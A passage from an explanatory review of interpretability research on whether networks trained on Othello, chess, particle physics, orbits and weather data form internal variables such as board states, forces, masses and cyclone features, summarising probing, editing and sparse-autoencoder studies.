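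Another network was trained on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game in which every square had a different symbol. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03 before rotation and 0.98 after it. Randomly shuffled directions reached only 0.68 after rotation. The network had therefore formed nearly the same arrangement of squares from both sets of symbols.

### Chess and player skill

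Chess is a harder test because there are six kinds of piece and the games usually come from people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks predicted ordinary chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

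A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of the six chess pieces in either colour, giving 13 options. It classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. If errors were independent across squares, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 right on about 77% of boards.

To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the input list of moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. Before the edit, many of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. However, removing one pawn also made the encoding of other pawns less distinct.

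The network also encoded how good the players were. Karvonen trained a linear probe on activations from the middle of the game to distinguish players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe trained on an untrained network. The network's input did not include the ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next move.

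Karvonen then calculated a skill direction and added it to the activations while the network played against Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger network's win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the direction lowered it to 11.9%. The drop is weak evidence on its own, because many kinds of interference make a network play badly. The improvement in games that began with 20 random moves is more convincing. The network won only 16.7% of these games, possibly because the random moves resembled weak play, and adding the skill direction raised this to 43.2%.

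### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Othello-GPT cannot track the board as a person would, by playing through the list of moves and updating the board after each one. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and information in a transformer flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier places in the list to later ones. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board after every move would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. If it completes the board for move 20 in its sixth layer, the first five layers cannot use that board when they process move 21.

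Finding the empty squares is simple because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The first layer copies information about earlier moves to the current place in the list of moves, and a linear probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Finding the discs' colours is harder because a disc can change colour many times.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network seems to work out the colours of the pieces from many small rules about particular parts of the board. One rule, in the first two layers, is roughly that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is often right, because the opponent's move to A4 must have trapped something and the line through B4 and C4 is one of the few places where that could have happened.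 But it also applies when B4 or C4 is "mine". In these cases the network reaches the right answer only in later layers, which correct the mistake.

Some neurons in the second half of the network respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns, and Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that identified groups of them almost perfectly (F1 scores above 0.99). Other neurons mainly tracked how far the game had progressed, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely available early. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the whole computation is a collection of independent rules of thumb, but they could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside them.

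*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated this search by describing each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions covered whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty", whether it had just changed colour, and whether it was the last move. Trees with at most four questions in a row predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the network's eight layers with an R² above 0.7. The other neurons, about 55% of the layer, lacked a good description of this kind.

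When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Switching those neurons off instead made its predictions much worse, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. For each playable square, they also chose two lines of discs that could make a move there legal, switched off the neurons whose rules matched one line, and used the other line as a control. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when the matching line made it legal and by 0.031 when the control line did.

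The difference was larger away from the centre of the board, where a move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the matching line and 0.8% with the control. The neurons therefore help with the patterns their rules describe. But in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must do some of the same work.

The network may sometimes find the legal moves without first computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first got all 64 squares right and which first got all the legal moves right. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and more often as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so simpler shortcuts may be enough. The network still uses the board at this stage, since edits to it in the second half of the game reduced the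 average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

Near the end of a game, probes read the board less accurately and the network's predictions get worse. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves was low at the start of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could also tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of mistake: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. Cao and colleagues did not edit these variables, so it is not clear whether the network uses them.

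### Accurate predictions without a coherent board

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping track of the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven will predict a legal move more than 99% of the time. The model has no information about the board, but it can predict an illegal move only once a column is full.

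Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations. Their compression test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both lists, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after each. For each pair, they generated 30 continuations from the first list and checked whether the network gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second list. If any move failed, the pair scored zero.

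The distinction test uses pairs of move lists that lead to different boards. Some continuations are legal on one board but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after one list and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts after only one list that really are legal on only one board.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to networks trained on driving directions in Manhattan. They built the directions from taxi data, using shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random walks through the streets.

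| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan networks predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes found the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. But the networks often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have needed bridges to pass over others. Correct directions with random mistakes added at the network's error rate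 produced a map much closer to the real one, so random mistakes do not explain the impossible streets.

The weakness has practical effects. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys, but only 8% when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with other legal turns. The championship Othello network normally produced entirely legal games, but only 66% were legal when they replaced 1% of its moves at random, and 5% when they replaced 10%. The synthetic-game network still produced legal games 99% of the time when they replaced half of its moves.

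The synthetic-game network, which Nanda and colleagues studied, passes all of the tests, so these results do not refute the Othello findings, although they are sometimes taken to. The version trained on championship games fails, and the probes had already found a less accurate board in it. The compression test is strict and depends on the 1% threshold, so it could unfairly penalize a network that assigns a very low probability to a legal move because the move is bad. But the experiment with replaced moves uses no threshold and separates the two networks just as clearly.

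The training data probably explain much of the difference. Random games reach a huge variety of boards, so a network does well only if its method works on almost any board. Skilled players reach a narrower range of boards and avoid bad moves, so a network trained only on their games has little evidence about which of the missing moves are illegal and which are just bad. The championship collection was also far smaller. Still, Karvonen's chess network formed an accurate and usable representation of the board from human games, at least for positions like those in the data.

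Chess networks still make illegal moves in positions unlike their training data. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and tested them against opponents programmed to choose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 could be led into illegal moves. The networks trained on ten million random games made one in at least 97% of games against the strongest opponent. A network trained on 16 million human games did so in about 38% of games, and in 86% when each game began with 60 random moves.

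Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the decoded boards and the moves. In the networks with the most training data, fewer than a fifth of the illegal moves that one attack caused would have been legal on the board the probe read, so an incorrect board was rarely the reason for them. The changes to the activations that would improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that would improve the predicted move.

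Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the boards played no causal part in most of their networks. However, they probed only the last layer. By then the network may have already computed its move, so any remaining board information would no longer affect it. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and editing that network's internal board changed its moves. Probing and editing earlier layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would show whether they work differently from Karvonen's.

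### A board computed by many rules

Othello-GPT has a board variable if its activations encode the board and later steps use that encoding, even if it computes the board with hundreds of rules of thumb. Similarly, a shop can keep a single stock record that a dozen employees update in different ways, and the record matters if the shop uses it to place orders.

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses that encoding to predict moves. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with 99.4% accuracy. They then deleted the probe's directions from the activations and trained a second probe, which was right 33% of the time, no better than chance. In Jiang's networks for nested brackets, by contrast, a second probe could recover the variable after the deletion. At that layer, at least, Othello-GPT appears to have a single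 linear encoding of the board. Editing this encoding changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board. Many of the neurons that identify legal moves also respond to simple combinations of "mine", "yours" and "empty", as we would expect if the encoding were their input.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "world model". Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal representation from which the current state can be reconstructed. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, it usually means a model that predicts how the state will change. Othello-GPT clearly has a world model in the first sense. The rules of thumb are evidence against it also having a compact, general procedure for updating the board, and its eight layers may be too few for one, since games last up to 60 moves.

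How the network computes the board still affects how far anyone can trust the encoding. Rules of thumb that are usually right can fail together in unusual positions, and late in the game the network may partly rely on other information. For eliciting latent knowledge, though, how the network encodes the board matters more than how it computes it. A reporter for Othello-GPT needs three directions for each of the 64 squares, and each direction has 512 numbers. That is about 98,000 numbers, for a network with 25 million weights. The reporter would not need to reproduce the rules of thumb, and it would report the board as the network had encoded it, including any mistakes.

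### The finest description of the game

An Othello board and whose turn it is determine every legal continuation, and the game has no more detailed state than this. Finding the board state inside a network therefore does not show that the network summarises detail, just as finding the grid in ARC's sensor example would not be the same as finding a glider.

The neurons that detect lines of discs combine several squares, but they are not good evidence of optional summaries either. The rules define a legal move by these lines, so any program that lists the legal moves has to check for them. Player skill in Karvonen's network is a better example of a variable beyond the board, but it is a hidden fact about the players that the network infers from their moves, not a summary of detail it already has. An example of a real summary in Othello would be which player is ahead. In random games the score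 has no effect on the next move, so encoding it would have done little to improve Othello-GPT's predictions.

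## Forces and masses in networks trained on particles and orbits

A network trained on particles usually receives every particle's position and velocity and predicts how each one will move. Its input leaves out the forces between the particles and, in some experiments, their masses, just as Othello-GPT's input leaves out the board. Physicists had to infer forces and masses from motion, so researchers have asked whether networks trained on motion form internal variables for them too.

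### A simulator made of particles

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, trained networks to simulate water, sand and a sticky material they call goop. The training data came from conventional simulators, which treat a material as thousands of particles. A graph network operates on nodes joined by edges. Here each particle is a node, and an edge joins any two particles that are closer than a fixed radius. One time step works like this:

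1. A small network turns each particle's last five velocities and its type of material into a list of 128 numbers. Another does the same for each edge, using the displacement and distance between the two particles.
2. For each edge, a network computes a message from the numbers for the edge and for the two particles it joins.
3. The simulator adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a network uses the sum to update that particle's 128 numbers. Steps 2 and 3 happen ten times, so information can travel across up to ten edges.
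4. A final network turns each particle's numbers into an acceleration a.
5. A fixed rule, which involves no learning, updates the velocity v and then the position p:

v′ = v + aΔt
p′ = p + v′Δt

The loss is the squared error in the accelerations over a single step. For longer forecasts, the simulator feeds its own predictions back in. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues added small random errors to the velocities during training, which made these rollouts more stable. A network trained on scenes of about 2,500 particles went on to simulate one with 85,000 for 5,000 steps. (The weather model GraphCast has a related design.)

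This learned simulator is micro-level by construction. It carries only the particles' positions, recent velocities and materials from one step to the next and discards everything else it has computed, so it cannot keep a running record of a wave or a pile of sand. Within a step, though, ten rounds of messages let one particle's numbers depend on those of many others. The network could therefore compute a larger-scale variable, but it would have to compute it again at the next step.

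Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues built a simulator that kept a solid cube rigid as it floated in a tank of water. It had no special mechanism for rigidity. The cube's particles had their own material label, but nothing in the design grouped them into an object. An earlier simulator had needed an extra layer of nodes for groups of particles, plus a rule that forced the cube's particles to keep their relative positions. Another, designed for fluids, let the cube lose its shape. Keeping the cube rigid doesn't require an object variable, because a cube holds together as long as each particle stays in the right place relative to its neighbours. The cube could keep its shape through local interactions alone, as a glider does in the Game of Life.

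### Forces in the messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, examined the messages in a simpler network of this kind. It simulated four or eight particles, with an edge between every pair and only one round of messages. The predicted acceleration of particle i is

aᵢ = ψ(xᵢ, Σⱼ φ(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where xᵢ contains the particle's position, velocity, mass and charge, φ is the network that computes messages, and ψ is the network that turns their sum into an acceleration. The training data contained accelerations but no forces. Multiplying a particle's acceleration by its mass gives the total force on it, so the total was never far from the training target. The data did not show how much of it came from each of the other particles.

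Suppose a particle of mass 2 is at (0, 0) and a particle of mass 3 is at (3, 4). Both are at rest, and they attract each other with a force of m₁m₂/r². They are 5 units apart, so the force has a size of 6/25 = 0.24. The force on the lighter particle points towards the heavier one, so it is (0.144, 0.192). Dividing by the lighter particle's mass gives an acceleration of (0.072, 0.096). With a time step of 1, the update rule above moves the particle to (0.072, 0.096).

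A network could make this prediction by using the force itself as the message. The message could also be (0.384, −0.288), which is the force doubled and turned 90 degrees clockwise, as long as ψ halves it and turns it back. With only two particles, other encodings would also work, such as the cube of the force.

With a third particle, the message can't be the cube of the force, because ψ receives only the sum of the messages. Forces of 1 and 2 along a straight line would produce messages of 1 and 8, which sum to 9. Forces of 0 and about 2.08 would produce the same sum, so ψ would give the same output for total forces of 3 and 2.08. Cranmer and colleagues show more generally that if a network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, ψ must act linearly on the messages. If the messages also have only as many components as the force, each component must be a linear function of the force.

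They tested this by training versions of the network that differed in the size of their messages. One version had 100 numbers per message. Another had only two or three, to match the number of dimensions in the simulation. A third had 100 numbers and a penalty on their size, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. They then took the two or three numbers that varied most and checked how well a linear function of the true force could predict them. The table gives the R² of this fit, followed by the network's prediction error in brackets:

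| System | 100 numbers | 2 or 3 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 (0.047) | 1.000 (0.046) | 1.000 (0.045) |
| 1/r² attraction, 2D | 0.004 (1.6) | 0.993 (1.6) | 0.990 (1.2) |
| Electric charges, 3D | 0.013 (1.2) | 0.980 (0.99) | 0.002 (0.94) |

When the messages were small, they were almost exactly linear functions of the true forces. The network must have used them, because messages are the only route by which one particle can affect another. The penalty worked equally well for springs and attraction but failed for charges, even though the network trained on charges made the best predictions of the three.

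The unrestricted networks predicted nearly as well as the others, but the test cannot show that they did so without forces. Unlike a probe, which would predict the force from the message, the test uses the force to predict the largest numbers in the message, and those numbers could vary for reasons that ψ ignores. The argument that ψ must be linear applies to messages of any size. If it holds even approximately, a weighted sum of the 100 numbers in the message would give the force, with weights that may depend on the receiving particle. Keeping messages small may therefore make forces easier to find, rather than cause them to form.

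Cranmer and colleagues also recovered the laws themselves, using symbolic regression. This method searches through combinations of operations such as addition, division and powers for a formula that is both short and accurate. For springs in two dimensions, it described the most important number in the message as approximately

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the particles. (This version combines nearly equal terms and drops a tiny constant.) The result is zero when r is 1, the natural length of the springs, and changes sign depending on whether the spring is stretched or compressed. For 1/r² attraction in three dimensions, the formula was

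(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)m₂/r³

which falls with the square of the distance, since Δx and Δy grow in proportion to r. It includes the mass of the particle that sends the message but not of the one that receives it. The receiver's mass multiplies the force and then divides it again to give the acceleration, so the network can leave it out. Strictly speaking, this message encodes a contribution to acceleration.

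Another version of the network assigned an energy to each pair of particles and calculated the motion from the total. For charged particles, symbolic regression found a pair energy of 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form. Many neural models of atomic forces, which chemists use as a fast substitute for quantum calculations, similarly add up an energy for each atom and derive the forces from how the total changes as atoms move. But their training data usually include the forces, so finding forces inside them would show little. The energies of individual atoms have no labels, but the same total can be divided in many ways, so a model's division need not have physical meaning.

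### Masses from the solar system

In these simulations the masses were part of the input. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) left them out and trained a graph network on 30 years of motion of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The positions came from NASA's Horizons system, which fits a gravitational model to observations, so the data were much cleaner than raw telescope measurements.

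The network computed an interaction for every pair of bodies from their displacement and one adjustable number for each body. It then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by that body's number. Under Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so the adjustable number serves as the mass. The design also included Newton's third law by making the interactions on the two bodies in a pair equal and opposite. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1 and fitted the others during training.

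After training, the numbers matched the true masses with an average error of about 9.1%. The errors were largest for bodies that have little effect on others, such as Venus, which has no moons, because the masses of such bodies barely affect the data. In the two-particle example, doubling the lighter particle's mass from 2 to 4 doubles the force on it, but its acceleration stays the same because the extra mass cancels out. The only visible change is that the other particle's acceleration rises from 0.08 to 0.16.

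Symbolic regression on the learned interaction then found

F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and G is a constant. This is Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues put the formula in place of the network's interaction function and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error to about 1.6%. The formula also gave more accurate long forecasts than the network it came from. The network's predicted orbits began to drift after several months, probably because small errors build up over steps of 30 minutes.

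The masses are hidden variables whose values were learned in training, but Lemos and colleagues supplied the concept of mass by giving each body one number and specifying how it would affect acceleration. They list Newton's second and third laws among the assumptions that made the discovery possible. The result is good evidence that motion contains enough information to recover masses and the law of gravitation, but much weaker evidence that a network without these assumptions would form either.

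### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

A transformer has no built-in pairs, sums or masses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed still.

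They then fine-tuned the network (continued its training on a new task) to output the force on each planet in our solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions at the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression to its answers. Symbolic regression produced a different law for each of five samples of systems. One of these laws, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance. A simple method that averaged the two most similar labelled examples, and had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, yielded Newton's law in all five samples.

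The poor predictions and the disagreement between the laws matter more than the strangeness of the formulas. Symbolic regression has to return some formula, and the search allowed sines and cosines, so any poor set of predictions could produce a law this strange.

A more serious concern is that a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, which the force depends on, because in these simulations the planets did not affect each other and the star barely moved. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by labelling two points on every test orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The resulting force law was still wrong, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

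### The inductive bias probe

The force experiments are part of a broader method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when the data fit more than one. For example, if a network has learned that only the board matters in Othello, after fine-tuning on a few examples it should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same board.

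For Othello, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 lists of moves with the labels of their boards.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the labels.
3. Record its answers for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let m(x) be a fine-tuned network's answer for the list x. There are two scores, each averaged over the repetitions:

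R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same board)
D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different boards)

If two lists lead to the same board and get matching answers in 80 of the 100 repetitions, that pair contributes 0.8 to R-IB. A network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so both are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 for R-IB and 0.624 for D-IB. An untrained one scored 0.708 and 0.843, so by these measures learning the game did not help. The trained network was especially likely to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned a different type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

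For orbits, the labels were random linear functions of the masses and the planet's relative position and relative velocity. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for similar physical states and different answers for different ones, but the trained transformer often did neither.

The probe tests whether the board guides how the network learns new tasks, so these results need not contradict the strong evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it. The probe may also be too strict. If a network encodes the board square by square, two boards that differ by one disc produce similar activations, and a network fine-tuned on 100 examples will tend to give them the same answer. D-IB counts that as a failure, although the network may encode both boards perfectly.

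Vafa and colleagues themselves got better results on less arbitrary tasks. When they fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not been trained on Othello. The improvements were smaller when the task was to compare the two halves of the board or count discs along the edges. Training on moves had clearly helped the transformer answer questions about the board. The failure on orbits is harder to explain away, because force is a simple function of the physical state and the network could not predict it even in familiar solar systems.

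### Kepler or Newton

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses several decades before Newton explained them with a force. Either description can be used to predict where a planet will go. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated which one transformers learn, and why the network that Vafa and colleagues trained did not produce Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues first looked at how that network represented position. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circle became four blurred clusters. The researchers argue that a network with such a poor map cannot calculate distances, and therefore cannot calculate forces. This is probably not the whole explanation,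 because the network predicted positions very accurately and so must have recovered them in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly or in later layers.

They then trained small transformers directly on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to make rollouts more stable. The data were simpler, with a single planet, a fixed star and the same strength of gravity in every system. They varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use.

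Two positions are enough for a good prediction if the network computes the force:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³

For example, suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is at (1, 0), and one time step of 0.2 earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The gravity term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. With more past positions, a network could instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

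Linear probes found both descriptions, depending on the context length:

| Context length | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made more accurate long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues think this is because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points.

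The label "Kepler or Newton" overstates the contrast, since an R² of 0.9 is still high. When the strength of gravity is fixed, position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse, so any network that tracks the planet accurately has the information for both. The evidence also comes only from linear probes. To test whether the networks use the ellipse, researchers could increase its encoded size and check whether the network predicts a larger orbit. The short-context network would also need to pass the fine-tuning test, because a network can encode the force and still learn a poor force law from a few labels.

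Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did use a fine-tuning test, keeping the binned coordinates and giving each network 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force by the cosine of its angle to the true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337 over 16 combinations of planet and time step. Another network, which used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved, averaged 0.544. Neither change gave it any information about forces during the original training.

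Most of that improvement remained when Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning. Still, a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, and the result comes from a single training run. The experiment supports the view that modest changes to the set-up affect how easily a transformer learns about forces, but it did not produce a network that follows Newton's law.

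Christou and colleagues also found that a network's forecasts can become more accurate while its physics becomes less correct. A planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance and sideways speed, should stay constant throughout an orbit. Adding a component that compared pairs of bodies reduced the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063, but the predicted angular momentum drifted more than before. When they trained the ordinary transformer to report angular momentum as well as positions, its position error fell in all five training runs. Angular momentum was therefore useful for prediction, but the transformer had not learned to make full use of it through ordinary training.

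### Forces belong to the level of the particles

A mass is a property of one particle, and a force acts between two. Both are part of the rule that moves the particles, so a pure micro-level simulator should contain them or something equivalent. They resemble the number of live neighbours in the hand-built Life network, not a higher-level pattern such as a glider. Finding forces in a network shows that training on motion can produce physical quantities that nobody labelled, but not that the network groups particles into objects or forms other summaries.

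Cranmer and colleagues also applied their method to a simulation of dark matter, in which clumps called halos form. They trained a network to predict how dense the matter is around each halo from the masses, positions and speeds of nearby halos. Symbolic regression on the network produced a new formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. However, the input already represented each halo as a single object, so the network did not have to find the halos among the particles.

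The ellipse in Liu and colleagues' networks is closer to a summary variable, because a few numbers replace a hundred past positions. A network given that many positions could have calculated the force from the last two alone, but its activations encoded the ellipse more accurately than the force. However, the ellipse summarises one planet's path over time and does not combine many parts into a larger whole.

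The floating cube would make a better test, because its tilt depends on the positions of many particles and no single particle's input contains it. After each round of messages, researchers could probe the 128 numbers for one particle in the cube to see whether they encode the tilt. They could compare the results with those from the same probe on an untrained simulator and from a probe on the positions of that particle's immediate neighbours. If the probe on the trained simulator did better than both, they could change the encoded tilt and check whether the whole cube responded as a solid body.

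## Cyclones and vortices in networks trained on grids of physical values

A tropical cyclone is a pattern across many values in a grid of winds and pressures, roughly as the floating cube is a pattern across many particles. Networks that forecast weather and fluid flows learn to predict the next grid from earlier ones, without labels for storms or vortices. These networks are the closest real counterparts to the Game of Life predictor, but the match isn't exact because the temperature at a grid point is already an average over a large volume of air.

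### How GraphCast makes a forecast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a weather model of the same name, trained on records of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017. The records, called ERA5, combine observations with a conventional weather model. They cover the globe with 1,038,240 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 5 surface values, such as temperature and sea-level pressure, and 6 others, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. That makes 227 values per point and about 236 million for the whole globe.

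GraphCast receives the current state and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It also receives some background information: latitude and longitude, land and sea, the height of the ground, incoming sunlight, and the time of day and year. One prediction works like this:

1. An encoder transfers the grid values to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. Each node holds 512 numbers.
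2. Sixteen layers of message passing, the method that the particle simulators use, update the numbers at each node. Some edges of the mesh are very long, so information can cross an ocean in a few layers.
3. A decoder turns the numbers at nearby nodes into a change in each grid value, and GraphCast adds these changes to the current state.

To make a longer forecast, GraphCast uses its own predictions as input for the next step. Like the particle simulators, it keeps none of its internal numbers from one step to the next.

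The mesh is coarser than the data, with nodes a little over 100 km apart and about 25 grid points per node. The design therefore involves some averaging, but a cyclone is several hundred kilometres wide, so it still covers many nodes.

GraphCast's loss is a weighted average of the squared errors in the grid values, with no term for storms. Yet GraphCast predicted the paths of cyclones in 2018–2021 more accurately than the leading conventional model, at lead times from 18 hours to almost five days. Lam and colleagues located the storms by running a separate tracking program on the forecasts. This program finds cyclones in GraphCast's output as a glider detector finds gliders in a Life grid, so the accurate tracks do not show that the network itself has a variable for cyclones.

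### A feature that follows cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for such a variable in the activations after layer 8, halfway through the network. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on about 2.4 billion lists of 512 numbers, with one list for every node at six-hour intervals over four decades. They then compared the SAE's features with maps from 2019–2021 on which people had marked cyclones. The best feature had an F1 of 0.48, far higher than that of any one of the 512 numbers. It was active in every major ocean basin where cyclones form, and the location of its activity moved with Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis.

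Such a score could mean, for example, that the feature marks 60% of the nodes inside cyclones and 40% of the nodes it marks are correct. This is far better than chance for something so rare, but the marked nodes match a storm's outline only roughly.

The contrast with single numbers shows that the SAE found a useful direction, but the study did not include an equally simple detector on the raw winds and pressures. An obvious candidate is vorticity, a measure of local rotation:

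ζ = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

where u is the eastward wind, v is the northward wind, and x and y are distances to the east and north. Suppose the wind blows anticlockwise around a point at 20 metres per second, measured 100 km away on each side. Then v changes by 40 metres per second over 200 km from west to east, and u changes by −40 over the same distance from south to north, so ζ is 0.0004 per second. On a grid, this is just a weighted sum of neighbouring winds. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that a feature of this kind might only be marking places where vorticity is high.

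They also trained an SAE on an untrained copy of GraphCast. Its features had the same daily and yearly cycles, because the weather itself has them, but they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. The trained network's features looked much more like weather. This comparison was visual and covered only the 20 most active features, so it did not measure how well the untrained network's best feature would have detected cyclones.

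Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, found a similar feature in SONNY, a transformer-based weather model smaller than GraphCast. The feature was most active on 14 September 2018, when its strongest activation was within three degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut.

### One storm, several features

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on layer 8 from different random starts to check whether the cyclone feature depended on one SAE's training run. (This is a different group from the one that compared Kepler and Newton.) They tested the features on 205 cyclones at 2,115 points in time during 2018 and 2019.

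Their main SAE had a leading feature much like the earlier one, with a median F1 of 0.512 for the storm's position. It also matched the pattern of low pressure around the centre, with a rank correlation of 0.644. The next three features had F1 scores of 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. To measure how widely a property is spread, Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of features:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

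where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. One feature with the whole score gives N = 1, and four equal features give N = 4. The four F1 scores above have shares of 0.49, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.15, so N is about 3.1.

Over the whole dictionary, N was 18.5 for position and 59.5 for pressure structure. A smaller group of features, with an effective number of about 4.4, was shared by both properties. N was 703 for intensity, but that figure probably means little, because a feature could contribute just by doing slightly better than one that was always zero.

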